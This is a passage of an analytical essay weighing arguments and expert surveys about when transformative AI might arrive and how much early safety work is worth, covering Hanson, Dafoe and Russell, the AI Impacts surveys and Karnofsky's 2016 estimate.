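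The early case can also lose all its weight if too little work can be done in time to solve the problem. Logarithmic returns are a plausible assumption when nobody knows how hard a problem is, but Cotton-Barratt pointed out that the assumption fails when part of the difficulty is known. Suppose any solution needs 1,000 person-years of routine checking, plus other work. If AI arrives after only 100 person-years, one more person-year will not help, and the model should give early arrival no weight even if it is quite likely. The same applies if a solution needs thirty years of consecutive steps and AI arrives sooner. The early case is worth working on only if people have some chance of finishing, or if a partial solution has some value.

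The figure of 2,000 person-years is also a guess. If people will have done only 500 person-years of work by the late arrival date, both cases have the same weight. Some evidence suggests that resources grow quickly. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* estimates that effective altruist funding grew by roughly 37% a year from 2015 to 2021, which is more than a sixfold increase, but still concludes that funders should probably be spending more now. The growth estimate covers money for every cause, and money doesn't turn into trained researchers at the same rate.

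More resources later also let people do more if AI arrives late, which weakens the argument from neglect. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, makes this objection. If AI takes longer, people concerned about it will have more money, more colleagues and a better understanding of the problem, and they may be able to pay AI systems to do some of the research. The note also drops Cotton-Barratt's simplifying assumption that success is equally valuable whenever AI arrives. By its rough estimates, a future without an AI takeover is worth 30–50% more if AI research is fully automated by 2035 rather than by 2027, mainly because a small group is more likely to seize power in the faster case.

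MacAskill and Taylor still find it plausible that experienced researchers who can start immediately should concentrate on the case where AI arrives early, because new people couldn't be trained in time to replace them. They think funders have more influence if AI arrives somewhat later, when more projects will be able to use large sums.

Estimates of the extra weight have not become much firmer since 2015. Compared with arrival between 2029 and 2036, *Timelines to what* gives work three times as much influence if transformative AI arrives before 2029 and a third as much if it arrives after 2036. Work therefore has nine times as much influence in the earliest period as in the latest, compared with 15 times in the institute's median answers (1.5 × 10). The newer numbers are adapted from a slightly different question in an internal survey at Coefficient Giving and, according to the post, may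 be totally wrong.

### Hanson's case for waiting

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thought society should leave nearly all of this work until later and deal with problems as they appeared, partly because people understood so little about how future systems would be built. *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* (Hanson, 2017) compares future AI systems with firms, cities and governments, which are already more powerful than most individuals. The people who run these organisations usually have good reasons to keep them under control, and law, competition, social norms and politics restrain most of those that go wrong. Hanson saw no reason why the same methods should fail with AI.

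Hanson made an exception for "foom", a sudden jump, lasting between a few hours and a few months, in which one small team's AI improves itself until it is more powerful than the rest of the world combined. Courts and competitors would have no time to react, so safety would depend on the system's design before the jump. He stressed that foom requires more than AI being very intelligent or arriving soon. A small project would also have to outrun everyone else, including other AI projects, which he thought unlikely.

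Two years later, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he connected the argument to the shape of the arrival distribution. If AI will come in a single leap and the average wait is two centuries, there is a 1-in-200 chance every year, or almost 10% within twenty years. Hanson accepted that this would justify acting early. But if AI will come from a great many small improvements, it will take two centuries, give or take 10%, and arrival within twenty years is practically impossible. Anna and Clara disagree in the same way, and Hanson's view was close to Clara's. He pointed out that the best locomotives improved fairly smoothly, and that in every academic field the most cited papers account for a small share of all citations.

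Those records are reasonable evidence against a single leap, but gradual progress can still be fast. Hanson put human-level AI at least a century away, partly because experienced researchers reported slow progress in their own fields. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the best language models were barely coherent in 2019, the year of the interview, and could answer questions fluently by early 2023. His claim that progress comes in small steps could still be right, but this improvement makes his timeline much harder to defend.

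Hanson also doubted that people could do much useful work so far ahead. He asked the interviewers to imagine someone in the year 1000 building up a field to study nuclear war. He thought 10 to 100 people were enough to consider future problems in the abstract and notice when others should join them. He feared that if thousands of enthusiasts kept announcing a danger that didn't appear, the public would ignore the warning when it mattered. Cotton-Barratt had mentioned a similar risk, but thought people could guard against it.

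A little historical evidence supports him. AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) examined 20 leads on past attempts to prevent a problem at least a decade ahead. None was clearly as far-sighted as the physicist Leo Szilard's early efforts against the danger of nuclear weapons, though six deserved a closer look. Most of the people involved could learn from experience as they went along, as planners for Hurricane Katrina had learned from earlier hurricanes. The survey's researcher spent only about half an hour on each case, and the lack of known successes may mean that few people have tried. Still, anyone who gives early research a high chance of success should explain why AI would be different.

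The best reply to Hanson is that early work can be necessary even if AI doesn't improve in a sudden jump. In *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk* (2019), the computer engineer Wei Dai argued that gradual change might still leave people too little time. AI systems might take over the economy at a pace slow for them but fast for humans, and property rights might not survive a large gap in ability between humans and AI. If giving AI the right values takes a lot of resources, systems without those values could also get ahead, and safer ones might never catch up.

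In the comments, Hanson replied that solving a problem depends mostly on the total resources people devote to it, so they could save their money and spend more once they saw signs of trouble. Another commenter answered that fifty mediocre physicists could not have replaced Einstein, and that fifty Einsteins would not have discovered general relativity fifty times as fast. Dai added that a researcher who stops working today doesn't cause more researchers to exist later. A funder who saves money today will later add it to a pool that is probably already large, and it may be as hard then to turn money into good researchers as it is now.

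These replies rely on the considerations that Ord called serial depth and Cotton-Barratt called diminishing returns. If safety research takes thirty years and the signs come ten years before AI does, people have to start before the signs appear, however gradual the change. Dai thought the safest approaches might require answers to philosophical problems that could take a century to solve. Hanson doubted that philosophy would help much, and expected most of the useful work to begin once people could examine real systems. If he is right, thirty years of early research may achieve little, and waiting does less harm than Dai supposed.

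Hanson's exception applies more broadly than he intended. One commenter considered a 50% chance of foom, and supposed that without foom, warning signs would attract ten times as much funding. Today's money should then go to preparing for foom, because later funders can pay for work on the gradual case. With logarithmic returns, the same conclusion holds for any probability of foom above one in eleven. Preparing for a sudden jump can therefore deserve most of the money already set aside for AI safety even if the jump is unlikely, although this doesn't show how much to set aside.

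Much of the remaining disagreement was about the probability of early arrival. Dai quoted Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who preferred to state probabilities for the next 10 or 20 years because he found them more useful for decisions than a median. Christiano put the chance that human labour would be obsolete at around 15% within 10 years and 35% within 20. Hanson called these numbers "crazy extreme predictions" and said he would happily bet against them. But he told AI Impacts that he had no objection to Christiano's research if existing techniques were likely to produce broadly human-level AI within 20 years. He said the whole issue was how plausible this was.

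## What expert surveys said about early arrival, and two opposite readings

Christiano's estimate of a 35% chance within twenty years and Hanson's dismissal of it were each one researcher's judgement. Writers who wanted a less personal number usually quoted surveys of AI experts, most often the one by the philosopher Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gives the full results, and a short version came out in 2014.

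Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom questioned four groups in 2012 and 2013 about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a machine that could match a typical person at most jobs. Respondents gave the years by which they thought HLMI would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely to exist if nothing seriously disrupted science. The first group had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, where many people were critical of bold claims. The second had attended two conferences on artificial general intelligence, and most of them were committed to that goal. The others were the members of a Greek professional association for AI and the 100 most cited living AI authors, known as the TOP100.

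| Group | Replies | 10% year (median) | 10% year (mean) | 50% year (median) | 90% year (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2043 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2033 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek association | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2033 | 2050 | 2093 |
| TOP100 | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2034 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2036 | 2040 | 2075 |

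The first two groups, which supplied 115 of the 170 replies, came from conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted. In his October 2015 review, Muehlhauser relied on the TOP100 instead. He thought it was the only group in any survey so far that consisted of AI scientists, was not mostly enthusiasts for HLMI, and had an objective rule for membership. But only 29 of the 100 replied, and the other 71 may have thought differently. Müller and Bostrom pressed 17 of those who hadn't replied, and the two who then answered gave earlier dates than the rest of the group had on average. This is slight evidence against the suspicion that sceptics were less likely to reply.

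Relative to how far away the dates are, the groups differ about as much on their median 10% years as on their 90% years. Counting from when each group replied, the 10% years are 7 to 11 years away and the 90% years about 52 to 80, so in both cases the longest wait is about one and a half times the shortest. The groups seem to agree most about early arrival because their 10% years are at most four years apart, while their 90% years are up to 28 years apart. But a 10% year can't lie in the past, which leaves less room for disagreement.

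For the TOP100, the median year for a 10% chance of HLMI is 2024, and the mean is 2034. The median indicates that about half of these researchers gave HLMI at least a 10% chance by 2024. The mean is later because respondents could name any year from 2012 to 5000, so a few very late answers outweigh many early ones. If nine people answer 2020 and one answers 2200, for example, the mean is 2038, eighteen years later than nine of the ten answers. The median is therefore a better guide to what a typical respondent thought about early arrival.

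Both averages leave out anyone who answered "never". Only two of the 170 respondents thought the chance of HLMI would never reach 10%, while 28 thought it would never reach 90%. Many of those 28 therefore still gave a year by which the chance would reach 10%.

### The case for urgency

80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers that do a lot of good, was alarmed by the 70% interval of 10 to 120 years in Muehlhauser's review. In its January 2016 article *Is now the time to do something about AI?*, it took the interval to imply a significant probability of human-level AI within twenty years. It also cited the TOP100's estimates of when there would be a 10% chance of human-level AI, which had a median of about ten years away and a mean of about twenty. The article compared the situation to being told that aliens had a 10% chance of arriving on Earth within twenty years.

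Muehlhauser's 70% interval of 10 to 120 years gives about a 32% chance of arrival within twenty years if the tails are equal, with 15% before year 10, and the curve is lognormal like Boris's. But Muehlhauser had also predicted no HLMI within ten years. If the whole 30% outside the interval therefore falls after year 120, and the other 70% is spread evenly over the interval, the chance is only about 6%. His alternative interval of 15 to 90 years gives 24% with equal tails and a lognormal curve.

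80,000 Hours was therefore right that the interval allows for early arrival, but how likely it makes early arrival depends on assumptions that Muehlhauser didn't state. The urgency comes from the interval's lower end, which was the part he contradicted, rather than from uncertainty itself. An interval of 60 to 720 years is just as wide in proportion, but the same kind of curve would put only about 2.5% of its probability within twenty years.

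The comparison with aliens is a good answer to anyone who thinks a 10% chance is too small to bother with. Few governments would ignore such a warning just because the aliens probably wouldn't come. But people would also want to know who had issued it. A 10% estimate from astronomers who had spotted an approaching object would deserve more trust than one based on 29 questionnaires and an interval whose author called it unstable. The comparison also covers only one part of the insurance argument, the probability of arrival (p), and leaves out the share of the loss that preparation would remove (r).

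80,000 Hours did give some practical reasons to act. AI safety had raised several tens of millions of dollars in a year or two, and was now shorter of suitable people than of money. OpenAI had just launched with a promised billion dollars. 80,000 Hours expected it to speed up AI and bring more money into safety research, and thought either effect would strengthen the case for acting. This is plausible for someone choosing a career, since extra money makes a scarce researcher more useful, but less convincing for a small donor, whose contribution would matter less in a better-funded field.

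### Etzioni's poll

The dispute with sceptics about timing was already under way. In *Replies to people who argue against worrying about long-term AI safety risks*, Muehlhauser (2015) listed nine of his replies to critics and labelled six as being about timelines. One of the six was to Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, who soon produced his own survey.

AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* sets out the data. In March 2016 the professional society AAAI sent a single question on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its Fellows, whom it honours for sustained contributions to AI. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when the Fellows thought "we will achieve" it. Of the 80 who answered:

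- none chose the next 10 years;
- 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years;
- 67.5% chose more than 25 years;
- 25% chose never.

Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review that September. 92.5% of the Fellows thought superintelligence was more than 25 years away or would never arrive. Etzioni regarded anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", and he concluded that few experts considered AI a threat to humanity.

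The poll is weak evidence about early arrival because each Fellow could give only one answer. Anna, Boris and Clara all have median dates 40 years away, so each would have chosen "more than 25 years". Yet Anna gives a 35% chance of arrival within 25 years, Boris 17% and Clara 7%. Even a Fellow who chose "never" might have given superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving in the next twenty years.

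Suppose that every Fellow chose the option that contained their median date, or "never" if they had none. The six who chose 10 to 25 years would then have put the chance of arrival within 25 years at 50% or more, and the other 74 could have put it anywhere from zero to 50%. The group's average could be anywhere from 4% to 54%. That range includes 10%, so a funder with a break-even probability of 10% would learn almost nothing from the poll. No Fellow chose the next ten years as a best guess, but all 80 could still have put the chance of arrival in that period at 10%.

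An older single-answer poll produced similar results. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI, 123 people answered a question about when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Müller and Bostrom report that about 7% chose a date within 25 years, 41% chose more than 50 years and another 41% chose never. Single-answer polls may make experts look more dismissive of early arrival than surveys that ask when the chance of arrival will reach 10%, though the respondents and definitions also differed.

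### Dafoe and Russell's reply

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell answered Etzioni in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that the new results agreed with those Bostrom had cited. More than half of the people in Bostrom's data thought it would take over 25 years for even human-level AI to become 50% likely. Superintelligence is harder to build, so anyone who had seen those answers should have expected most Fellows to choose "more than 25 years". The argument is sound, though Dafoe wasn't neutral. The Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom worked, lists him as a research associate.

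Russell himself had chosen "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll, and Bostrom thought the experts' median dates gave too little weight to late arrival. Both men were among the best-known people to warn about AI, so a late date was clearly compatible with concern. Russell and Dafoe also pointed out that Etzioni's poll had no question about danger. The TOP100 were asked about it, and more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would have a bad or extremely bad effect.

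They joked that Etzioni's headline could just as well have been that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable. That headline would also have misread the survey, because a Fellow who chose a date was making a best guess and may have been far from certain.

Their other objection doesn't depend on early arrival. Dafoe and Russell asked whether people should ignore catastrophic risks because most experts think they are more than 25 years away, and said that by the same logic people would dismiss climate change. Russell has also argued that if a superior alien civilisation sent word that it would reach Earth in thirty years, people would start preparing as soon as they got the message.

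Russell's aliens are certain to come, on a known date that is not soon, whereas those of 80,000 Hours would probably never come but might come soon. His story justifies early preparation even for someone who expects arrival in thirty years and gives no weight to earlier dates, as long as preparation takes a long time and people know how to begin. Hanson doubted that people knew how to begin, and the story gives no reason to think they did. But it shows that some of the case for early work in this period rested on a best-guess date and a long lead time.

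Etzioni responded on 2 November 2016. He apologised for having quoted an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He welcomed what he took to be agreement that claims about AI risk should rest on data and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He wrote that "time will tell" on the remaining differences, and he didn't defend the 25-year horizon. Inverse quotes him as accepting that malevolent AI is a reasonable thing to think about over 50 or 100 years, though he didn't consider it urgent. He and Russell may have disagreed much less about when superintelligence was likely to arrive than about how far in advance work on its risks should start.

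### How the wording changed the answers

A larger survey soon showed that even a question about the 10% year can produce very different answers. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 responded in May and June 2016. They defined HLMI more strictly than Müller and Bostrom had, requiring unaided machines to accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

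Most respondents got a question about HLMI with that wording. Others first got questions about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and then one about full automation of labour, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Within each group, half the respondents named the number of years until the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half gave the chance for fixed periods, such as the next 10 or 20 years. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports the median answers to each version, while Grace and colleagues combined the two halves into a single forecast.

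| | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until 10% likely, median answer | 15 | 50 |
| Years until 50% likely, median answer | 40 | 90 |
| Chance within 20 years, median answer | 10% | 0.01% |
| Years until 10% likely, combined forecast | 9 | 20 |
| Years until 50% likely, combined forecast | 45 | 122 |

If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every occupation, so full automation of labour should come no later than HLMI. Yet in the median answers, full automation has a 0.01% chance within twenty years, a thousand times lower than the 10% for HLMI. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual need have contradicted themselves, but the group's answers are inconsistent. The $10 million research programme averts $100 million of loss on average if the chance is 10%, but only $100,000 if it is 0.01%.

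One possible explanation is that thinking about particular jobs reminds people of obstacles they overlook when asked a general question. When asked about the job of AI researcher, the median respondent thought it would take 50 years for automation to be 50% likely, ten years longer than for all tasks together, even though AI research is one of those tasks. The answers with later dates may therefore be more careful, but people can also become too pessimistic when they picture one difficult job after another. The survey doesn't show which answers are more accurate.

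Answers also depended on whether the survey asked for a year or a probability. Respondents asked for the year when HLMI would have a 50% chance of having arrived put it 40 years away, while those asked for the probability of HLMI within 40 years gave 30%. Grace and colleagues found an effect of this kind in all their forecasting questions. They knew of no clear evidence about which form is more accurate, so they averaged the two. Replacing arrival dates with the probability of arrival within a period would therefore probably make AI seem further off. Among people who gave probabilities for HLMI, the median was 1% within ten years and 10% within twenty. The twenty-year figure happens to match the 2016 estimate by Karnofsky, who put little trust in surveys.

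The 10% year also depends on how the answers are combined. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each respondent's three answers and then averaged the probabilities on all the curves, so a few people who expect AI soon can raise the early part of the forecast considerably. If nine people give a 1% chance and one gives 91%, the average is 10% but the median is 1%. Averaging years can instead make the date later, as with the TOP100's mean of 2034. Anyone who quotes "the experts' 10% year" should say what kind of average it is.

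Every version of the forecast from the HLMI question supports a chance of about 10% within twenty years, but only the combined forecast does on the occupations question. Anyone who cites this survey as evidence for early arrival has to explain why they trust the HLMI question more than the occupations question, or why they prefer the average to the median.

Averages also hide large differences between respondents. The combined forecast for a 50% chance of HLMI was 30 years away among respondents with first degrees from Asia and 74 years away among those with first degrees from North America. Yet according to AI Impacts, more than half of those who answered a question about disagreement thought their views on HLMI differed "not much" from the typical AI researcher's. Researchers who overestimate how far their colleagues agree with them may also be too confident in their own dates.

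### Later editions of the survey

AI Impacts has since repeated the survey three times. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* put a 50% chance of HLMI 37 years away. AI Impacts noted that the questions about tasks and occupations still got very different answers in the 2023 edition, which had 2,778 participants. The latest edition, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, but its responses date from December 2024.

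According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the year by which HLMI is 50% likely moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest edition. The expected wait has fallen from 45 years to 18. The 50% year for automating every occupation is now 2098, so the gap between the two dates has shrunk from 77 years to 56. The researchers who ran the survey still aren't sure what causes the gap.

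Only about 10% of the researchers invited to the latest edition of the survey responded. Portfolio adds that people at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences and in the journal from which AI Impacts drew its list. If researchers at those companies expect HLMI sooner than academics do, which seems likely, the survey's dates are later than the field as a whole would give.

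Results from single-answer polls have changed too. The news outlet Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 12.7% of them thought superintelligence might take more than 25 years, compared with 67.5% of Etzioni's Fellows. The new sample is small and the respondents are not AAAI Fellows, so the size of the change is uncertain. Neither poll shows what chance the people who gave that answer saw of arrival within ten years.

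Between the 2016 and 2023 surveys, the 10% year for HLMI in the combined forecasts moved later, from 2025 to 2027, while the 50% year moved 14 years earlier. For the automation of every occupation, the 10% year went from 2036 to 2037 and the 50% year from 2138 to 2116. This is partly because each year without HLMI removes the earliest dates from everyone's distribution, which pushes the 10% year later even as people become more confident that HLMI is near. The TOP100's median 10% year, 2024, passed without HLMI. That was the likelier outcome under their own forecasts, so it is hardly evidence that those researchers were wrong to give early arrival a 10% chance.

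## Open Philanthropy's 2016 estimate of at least 10% within twenty years

Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, had read the expert surveys and didn't think they could bear much weight. In the year before May 2016 he looked into the question himself, largely by talking to AI researchers. Karnofsky then wrote that there was a "nontrivial likelihood" of transformative AI within the next 20 years, by which he meant two things:

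- He put the probability at 10% or more and considered this view moderately robust. He was fairly, but not highly, confident that a maximally thorough investigation would also give at least 10%.
- He was highly confident that such an investigation would give at least 1%.

Both numbers are lower bounds, and Karnofsky gave no median date. In a companion post about what to do, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he called transformative AI "quite plausibly more than 100 years away".

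### What robustness adds

Robustness here means how well an estimate would hold up under further investigation. Two people may both give a 10% chance of rain, one after studying the weather charts and the other by guessing. Only the guesser should expect to change their estimate much after looking at the charts.

If Karnofsky had expected a thorough investigation to lower his estimate on average, he should have lowered it at once. So to be consistent, his probability before an investigation had to equal the average of the estimates he thought it might produce, weighted by how likely he thought each one was.

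Suppose "fairly confident" means 75% and "highly confident" means 95%. The investigation then has a 75% chance of giving 10% or more, a 20% chance of giving between 1% and 10%, and a 5% chance of giving less than 1%. The lowest possible average is 7.7% (0.75 × 10% + 0.2 × 1%). The statements about robustness therefore don't imply 10% on their own, and Karnofsky must also have expected some results well above these minimums. If the results in the three cases were 14%, 3% and zero, for example, the average would be 11.1%.

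If a funder has to decide today, only the average probability matters, but if it can investigate first, the robustness of the estimate matters too. A $10 million research programme that breaks even at 1% would still be worth its cost if the estimate later fell from 10% to 1%, so the funder has little reason to wait. Further investigation might show that a measure that breaks even at 8% isn't worth funding. Karnofsky's lower figure is therefore useful, since it supports cheap measures even if his main estimate is too high.

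### How Karnofsky changed his mind

Karnofsky had been a prominent sceptic. According to Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, his personal account, he first heard about the risk from AI in 2007. He thought the arguments from MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, were interesting, but few people with relevant expertise endorsed them. He assumed that the experts had good reasons which they weren't bothering to explain.

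In 2012 Holden Karnofsky published a long critique of MIRI that included his best guess at why experts were unconcerned about the risks of AI. He suggested that future AI might work as a tool that gives people information and leaves the decisions to them, rather than as an agent that pursues its own goals. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI, he began to suspect that most researchers had not considered the risks. He expected them to ignore or pan Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and was surprised by its favourable reception in 2014. After hearing reports from the Puerto Rico conference that preceded the 2015 open letter, he became convinced that the strong counterarguments he had imagined did not exist.

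Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise on risks from advanced AI. This reasonably explains the experts' silence, but it also removes a check on his judgement, because disagreement from well-known AI researchers carries less weight if nobody counts as an expert.

By early 2015 he regarded the problem of giving AI the right goals as a real risk. During that year he significantly changed his mind about how soon transformative AI might arrive, and came to think it might be near. The estimate of 10% strengthened a case that he already took seriously.

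### Surveys and computing trends

Karnofsky presented the surveys first because he thought readers would expect them to be the most useful evidence, although he gave them much less weight than his own discussions. The TOP100 respondents' average date for a 10% chance was 2024 or 2034, depending on the type of average, both within his twenty years. But he believed most respondents had answered off the cuff, without breaking the question into parts.

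He thought the survey dates could be too early, because people who answer such surveys may be unusually enthusiastic about AI. They could also be too late, because respondents may have projected past progress forwards without allowing for the field's growth. Google had paid $500 million for DeepMind, and one prominent researcher told him that industry had probably invested more in five years than governments had since the 1950s. An average also gives no extra weight to people working on the most promising approaches, who might know about progress that others have missed.

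Brief public statements by sceptics seemed even less useful to Karnofsky. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng had compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Karnofsky thought Ng might be right that some kinds of AI were hundreds or thousands of years away, but had found no systematic argument for this.

Computing trends gave him little more evidence. Affordable computers might already have matched the processing power of a human brain, and if not, they had a reasonable chance of doing so within twenty years. He acknowledged that this reveals very little about when anyone will write the necessary software. The trend only removes one possible reason for a low estimate, which is that affordable computers would not be powerful enough.

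### Deep learning and the number of breakthroughs

Karnofsky relied mainly on long technical discussions with his advisers Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic with Olah. He described the three as close friends who were relatively junior and not a representative sample of researchers, but clearly at the cutting edge of the field.

The chance of transformative AI within twenty years depended heavily on whether AI would need many specialised insights or only a few general ones. Reading scientific papers, choosing research questions and designing experiments may each need a different algorithm. Or the brain may use a small set of algorithms for nearly everything, in which case one discovery could bring progress on many tasks at once. Karnofsky thought the evidence from neuroscience and AI was compatible with both possibilities. Hanson expected many small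 improvements, which is close to the view that AI needs many specialised insights.

Recent results had made general methods look more promising. They came from deep learning, in which large neural networks learn from data, and Daniel Dewey, who had joined Open Philanthropy, compiled a list:

- In a standard test of image recognition, the best error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, while a trained human scored 5.1%.
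- The error rate on a standard speech-transcription task fell from about 24% in 2011 to about 8% in 2015.
- In March 2016 the program AlphaGo won four of five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players.
- A single system reached roughly human performance on many Atari video games, without special adjustments for each game.

These tasks have little in common except the method, which is good evidence that the method is general. But they all have clear scores and plenty of material to practise on, unlike most of a scientist's work. Karnofsky also noted that researchers had found it difficult to combine deep learning with logical reasoning.

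He saw a "live possibility" that more work on deep learning, perhaps with one to three further breakthroughs of similar scope, would be enough for transformative AI. He did no arithmetic with this range, but a simple model shows how much the number of breakthroughs needed matters. In the model, breakthroughs happen at random at some average rate, and transformative AI arrives once enough of them have occurred.

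| Breakthroughs needed | Chance within 20 years at one per decade | Chance within 20 years at one per two decades |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 63% |
| 3 | 32% | 8% |
| 6 | 1.7% | 0.06% |

If breakthroughs come once a decade on average, transformative AI is about twenty times less likely to arrive within twenty years if it requires six of them rather than three. An estimate of 10% is easy to defend if it requires three or fewer, and very hard to defend if it requires six or more.

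### The core open problems

To find out how much AI still lacked, the advisers spent several months writing a document on "core open problems", the kinds of reasoning that people can do but researchers had not yet reproduced. Open Philanthropy met at its offices with the three advisers and three other early-career researchers, and all six then worked on the document.

Karnofsky concluded from these discussions that the list of problems was not clearly long, that some of them might share a solution, and that more work on deep learning might solve many of them. He also concluded that none clearly required decades of trial and error or many major breakthroughs. He contrasted this with growing meat from stem cells, where he could name several difficult steps, some with slow experiments and regulatory delays. Taken together, the researchers' own estimates pointed to a 10% or greater chance of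 transformative AI within twenty years, and his figure rests more on these estimates than on anything else he reported.

Karnofsky admitted that there might be many core problems nobody in the group had thought of. Unsupervised learning, in which a system learns from data that people haven't labelled, might also prove hard enough to slow progress dramatically. The possibility of unknown problems also weakens the comparison with meat. People know roughly what a cultured steak has to be, so they can list the remaining steps. Nobody in 2016 knew how transformative AI would work, so a list of its obstacles could miss some. AI may have seemed to face fewer obstacles partly because people understood it less well.

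### False alarms and the burden of proof

Some people told Karnofsky to discount what AI researchers said because earlier researchers had been far too optimistic. He replied that he knew of only one clear period of excessive optimism, which ended in the 1970s, and that researchers had been fairly cautious since then. He also admitted that Open Philanthropy might well have believed that period's forecasts if it had existed then.

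This admission is less damaging to a 10% estimate than to a confident one. Someone who gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving in each of the three twenty-year periods between 1956 and 2016 would have expected a 73% chance (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) that it wouldn't arrive in any of them. Its failure to arrive is therefore only slight evidence against those estimates. The drawback is that Karnofsky's estimate is almost as hard to refute, because even if a 10% estimate is correct, there is a 90% chance that transformative AI won't arrive in the period.

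He accepted that a claim about something as extreme as transformative AI should face a fairly high burden of proof. He didn't think the burden was overwhelming, since the agricultural and industrial revolutions both happened within the last 10,000 years, and the industrial revolution within the last 300. If such revolutions happen twice every 10,000 years, the chance of another within twenty years is 0.4%. If they happen once every 300 years, it is about 6%. The higher figure is generous because the 300-year period begins just before a revolution, and because the figure includes revolutions with causes other than AI. This history can make 10% seem less outlandish, but most of the support for that estimate has to come from evidence about AI.

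Karnofsky also pointed out that the surveys implied at least a 90% chance of transformative AI well within 200 years, and that he had met very few people who thought it highly unlikely in the next few centuries. How much this supports his estimate of at least 10% within twenty years depends on how the probability is spread over time. Someone who gives a 90% chance within 200 years must put about 21% in the first twenty if they assume a constant yearly chance, as Anna does, but less than 0.1% if they use a lognormal curve like Boris's.

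### Four reasons why this was not a Pascal's mugging

Karnofsky had argued against Pascal's mugging before, including when people used it to raise money for work on AI. He still held that "I can't prove that the probability is very low" is a bad argument for a fairly high one. He gave four reasons why his own case was different:

- He and his colleagues had put a great deal of effort into the subject and felt that they had explored essentially every available angle.
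- Their findings could have led him to a figure below 10%. He would have given a much lower one if the core problems had been more numerous and varied, or if the advisers had thought early arrival less likely. Much later dates in the surveys, or computers that were decades from matching the brain, would have mattered too.
- He felt able to tell probabilities in this range apart. He gave 5% or less to some developments that might have looked about as likely before he investigated. One was that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within twenty years, and another was that a highly effective drug against many kinds of cancer would reach the market in that time.
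- He thought it very unlikely that his estimate would fall below 10% without at least six to twelve months of further investigation or new information.

He also said he could find no solid justification for a figure below 10%. This sounds close to the argument he rejected, because lacking reasons for 5% does not justify 10%. The case for 10% therefore depends on how much positive evidence each of his reasons provides.

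Someone who spends a year on a question with very little data may still have very little data at the end, though they are less likely to have missed something obvious.

The fact that the findings could have gone the other way is much better support. If Karnofsky had begun at 5%, raising his estimate to 10% would have required the advisers' findings to be about twice as likely in a world where transformative AI arrives within twenty years as in one where it doesn't, which seems achievable. Someone who began at 1% would need findings eleven times as likely, which is a lot to expect from a discussion among six people. If young researchers excited about deep learning would have reported few obstacles whether or not transformative AI would arrive within twenty years, the findings should barely change anyone's estimate.

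The comparison with meat and cancer drugs shows that Karnofsky didn't give 10% to every exciting technology, but not that he could reliably tell 5% from 10%. Testing whether events that a forecaster calls 10% likely happen 10% of the time rather than 5% would take well over a hundred resolved forecasts, and each of Karnofsky's examples takes twenty years to resolve.

His last reason concerns the estimate's stability, but an estimate can be stable simply because good evidence is unlikely to appear soon. He also thought that people might find a solid justification for going below 10% within a year if they put enough effort into looking, which suggests he was not highly confident in the estimate.

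These reasons answer the charge of Pascal's mugging. Karnofsky didn't invent a tiny probability and multiply it by enormous stakes, and he could say what would have lowered his number. But these reasons don't fully justify 10% rather than a few per cent. A sceptic who said 4% could accept everything he published about surveys, computers and deep learning. The remaining difference comes from his trust in the advisers' judgement.

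### What outsiders could check

Karnofsky wrote that he wasn't trying to be highly convincing, because his view came from many undocumented conversations. Readers could check his summary of surveys and trends, but he didn't think this evidence was enough to justify his estimate. Readers could also confirm with experts that transformative AI was possible in principle, and that nobody knew whether it needed many insights or few. He had not shared the list of core problems, and said that even with it, readers would struggle to judge whether the group had chosen the right ones. The only remedy he could think of was for readers to become technical experts or find advisers they trusted as much as he trusted his.

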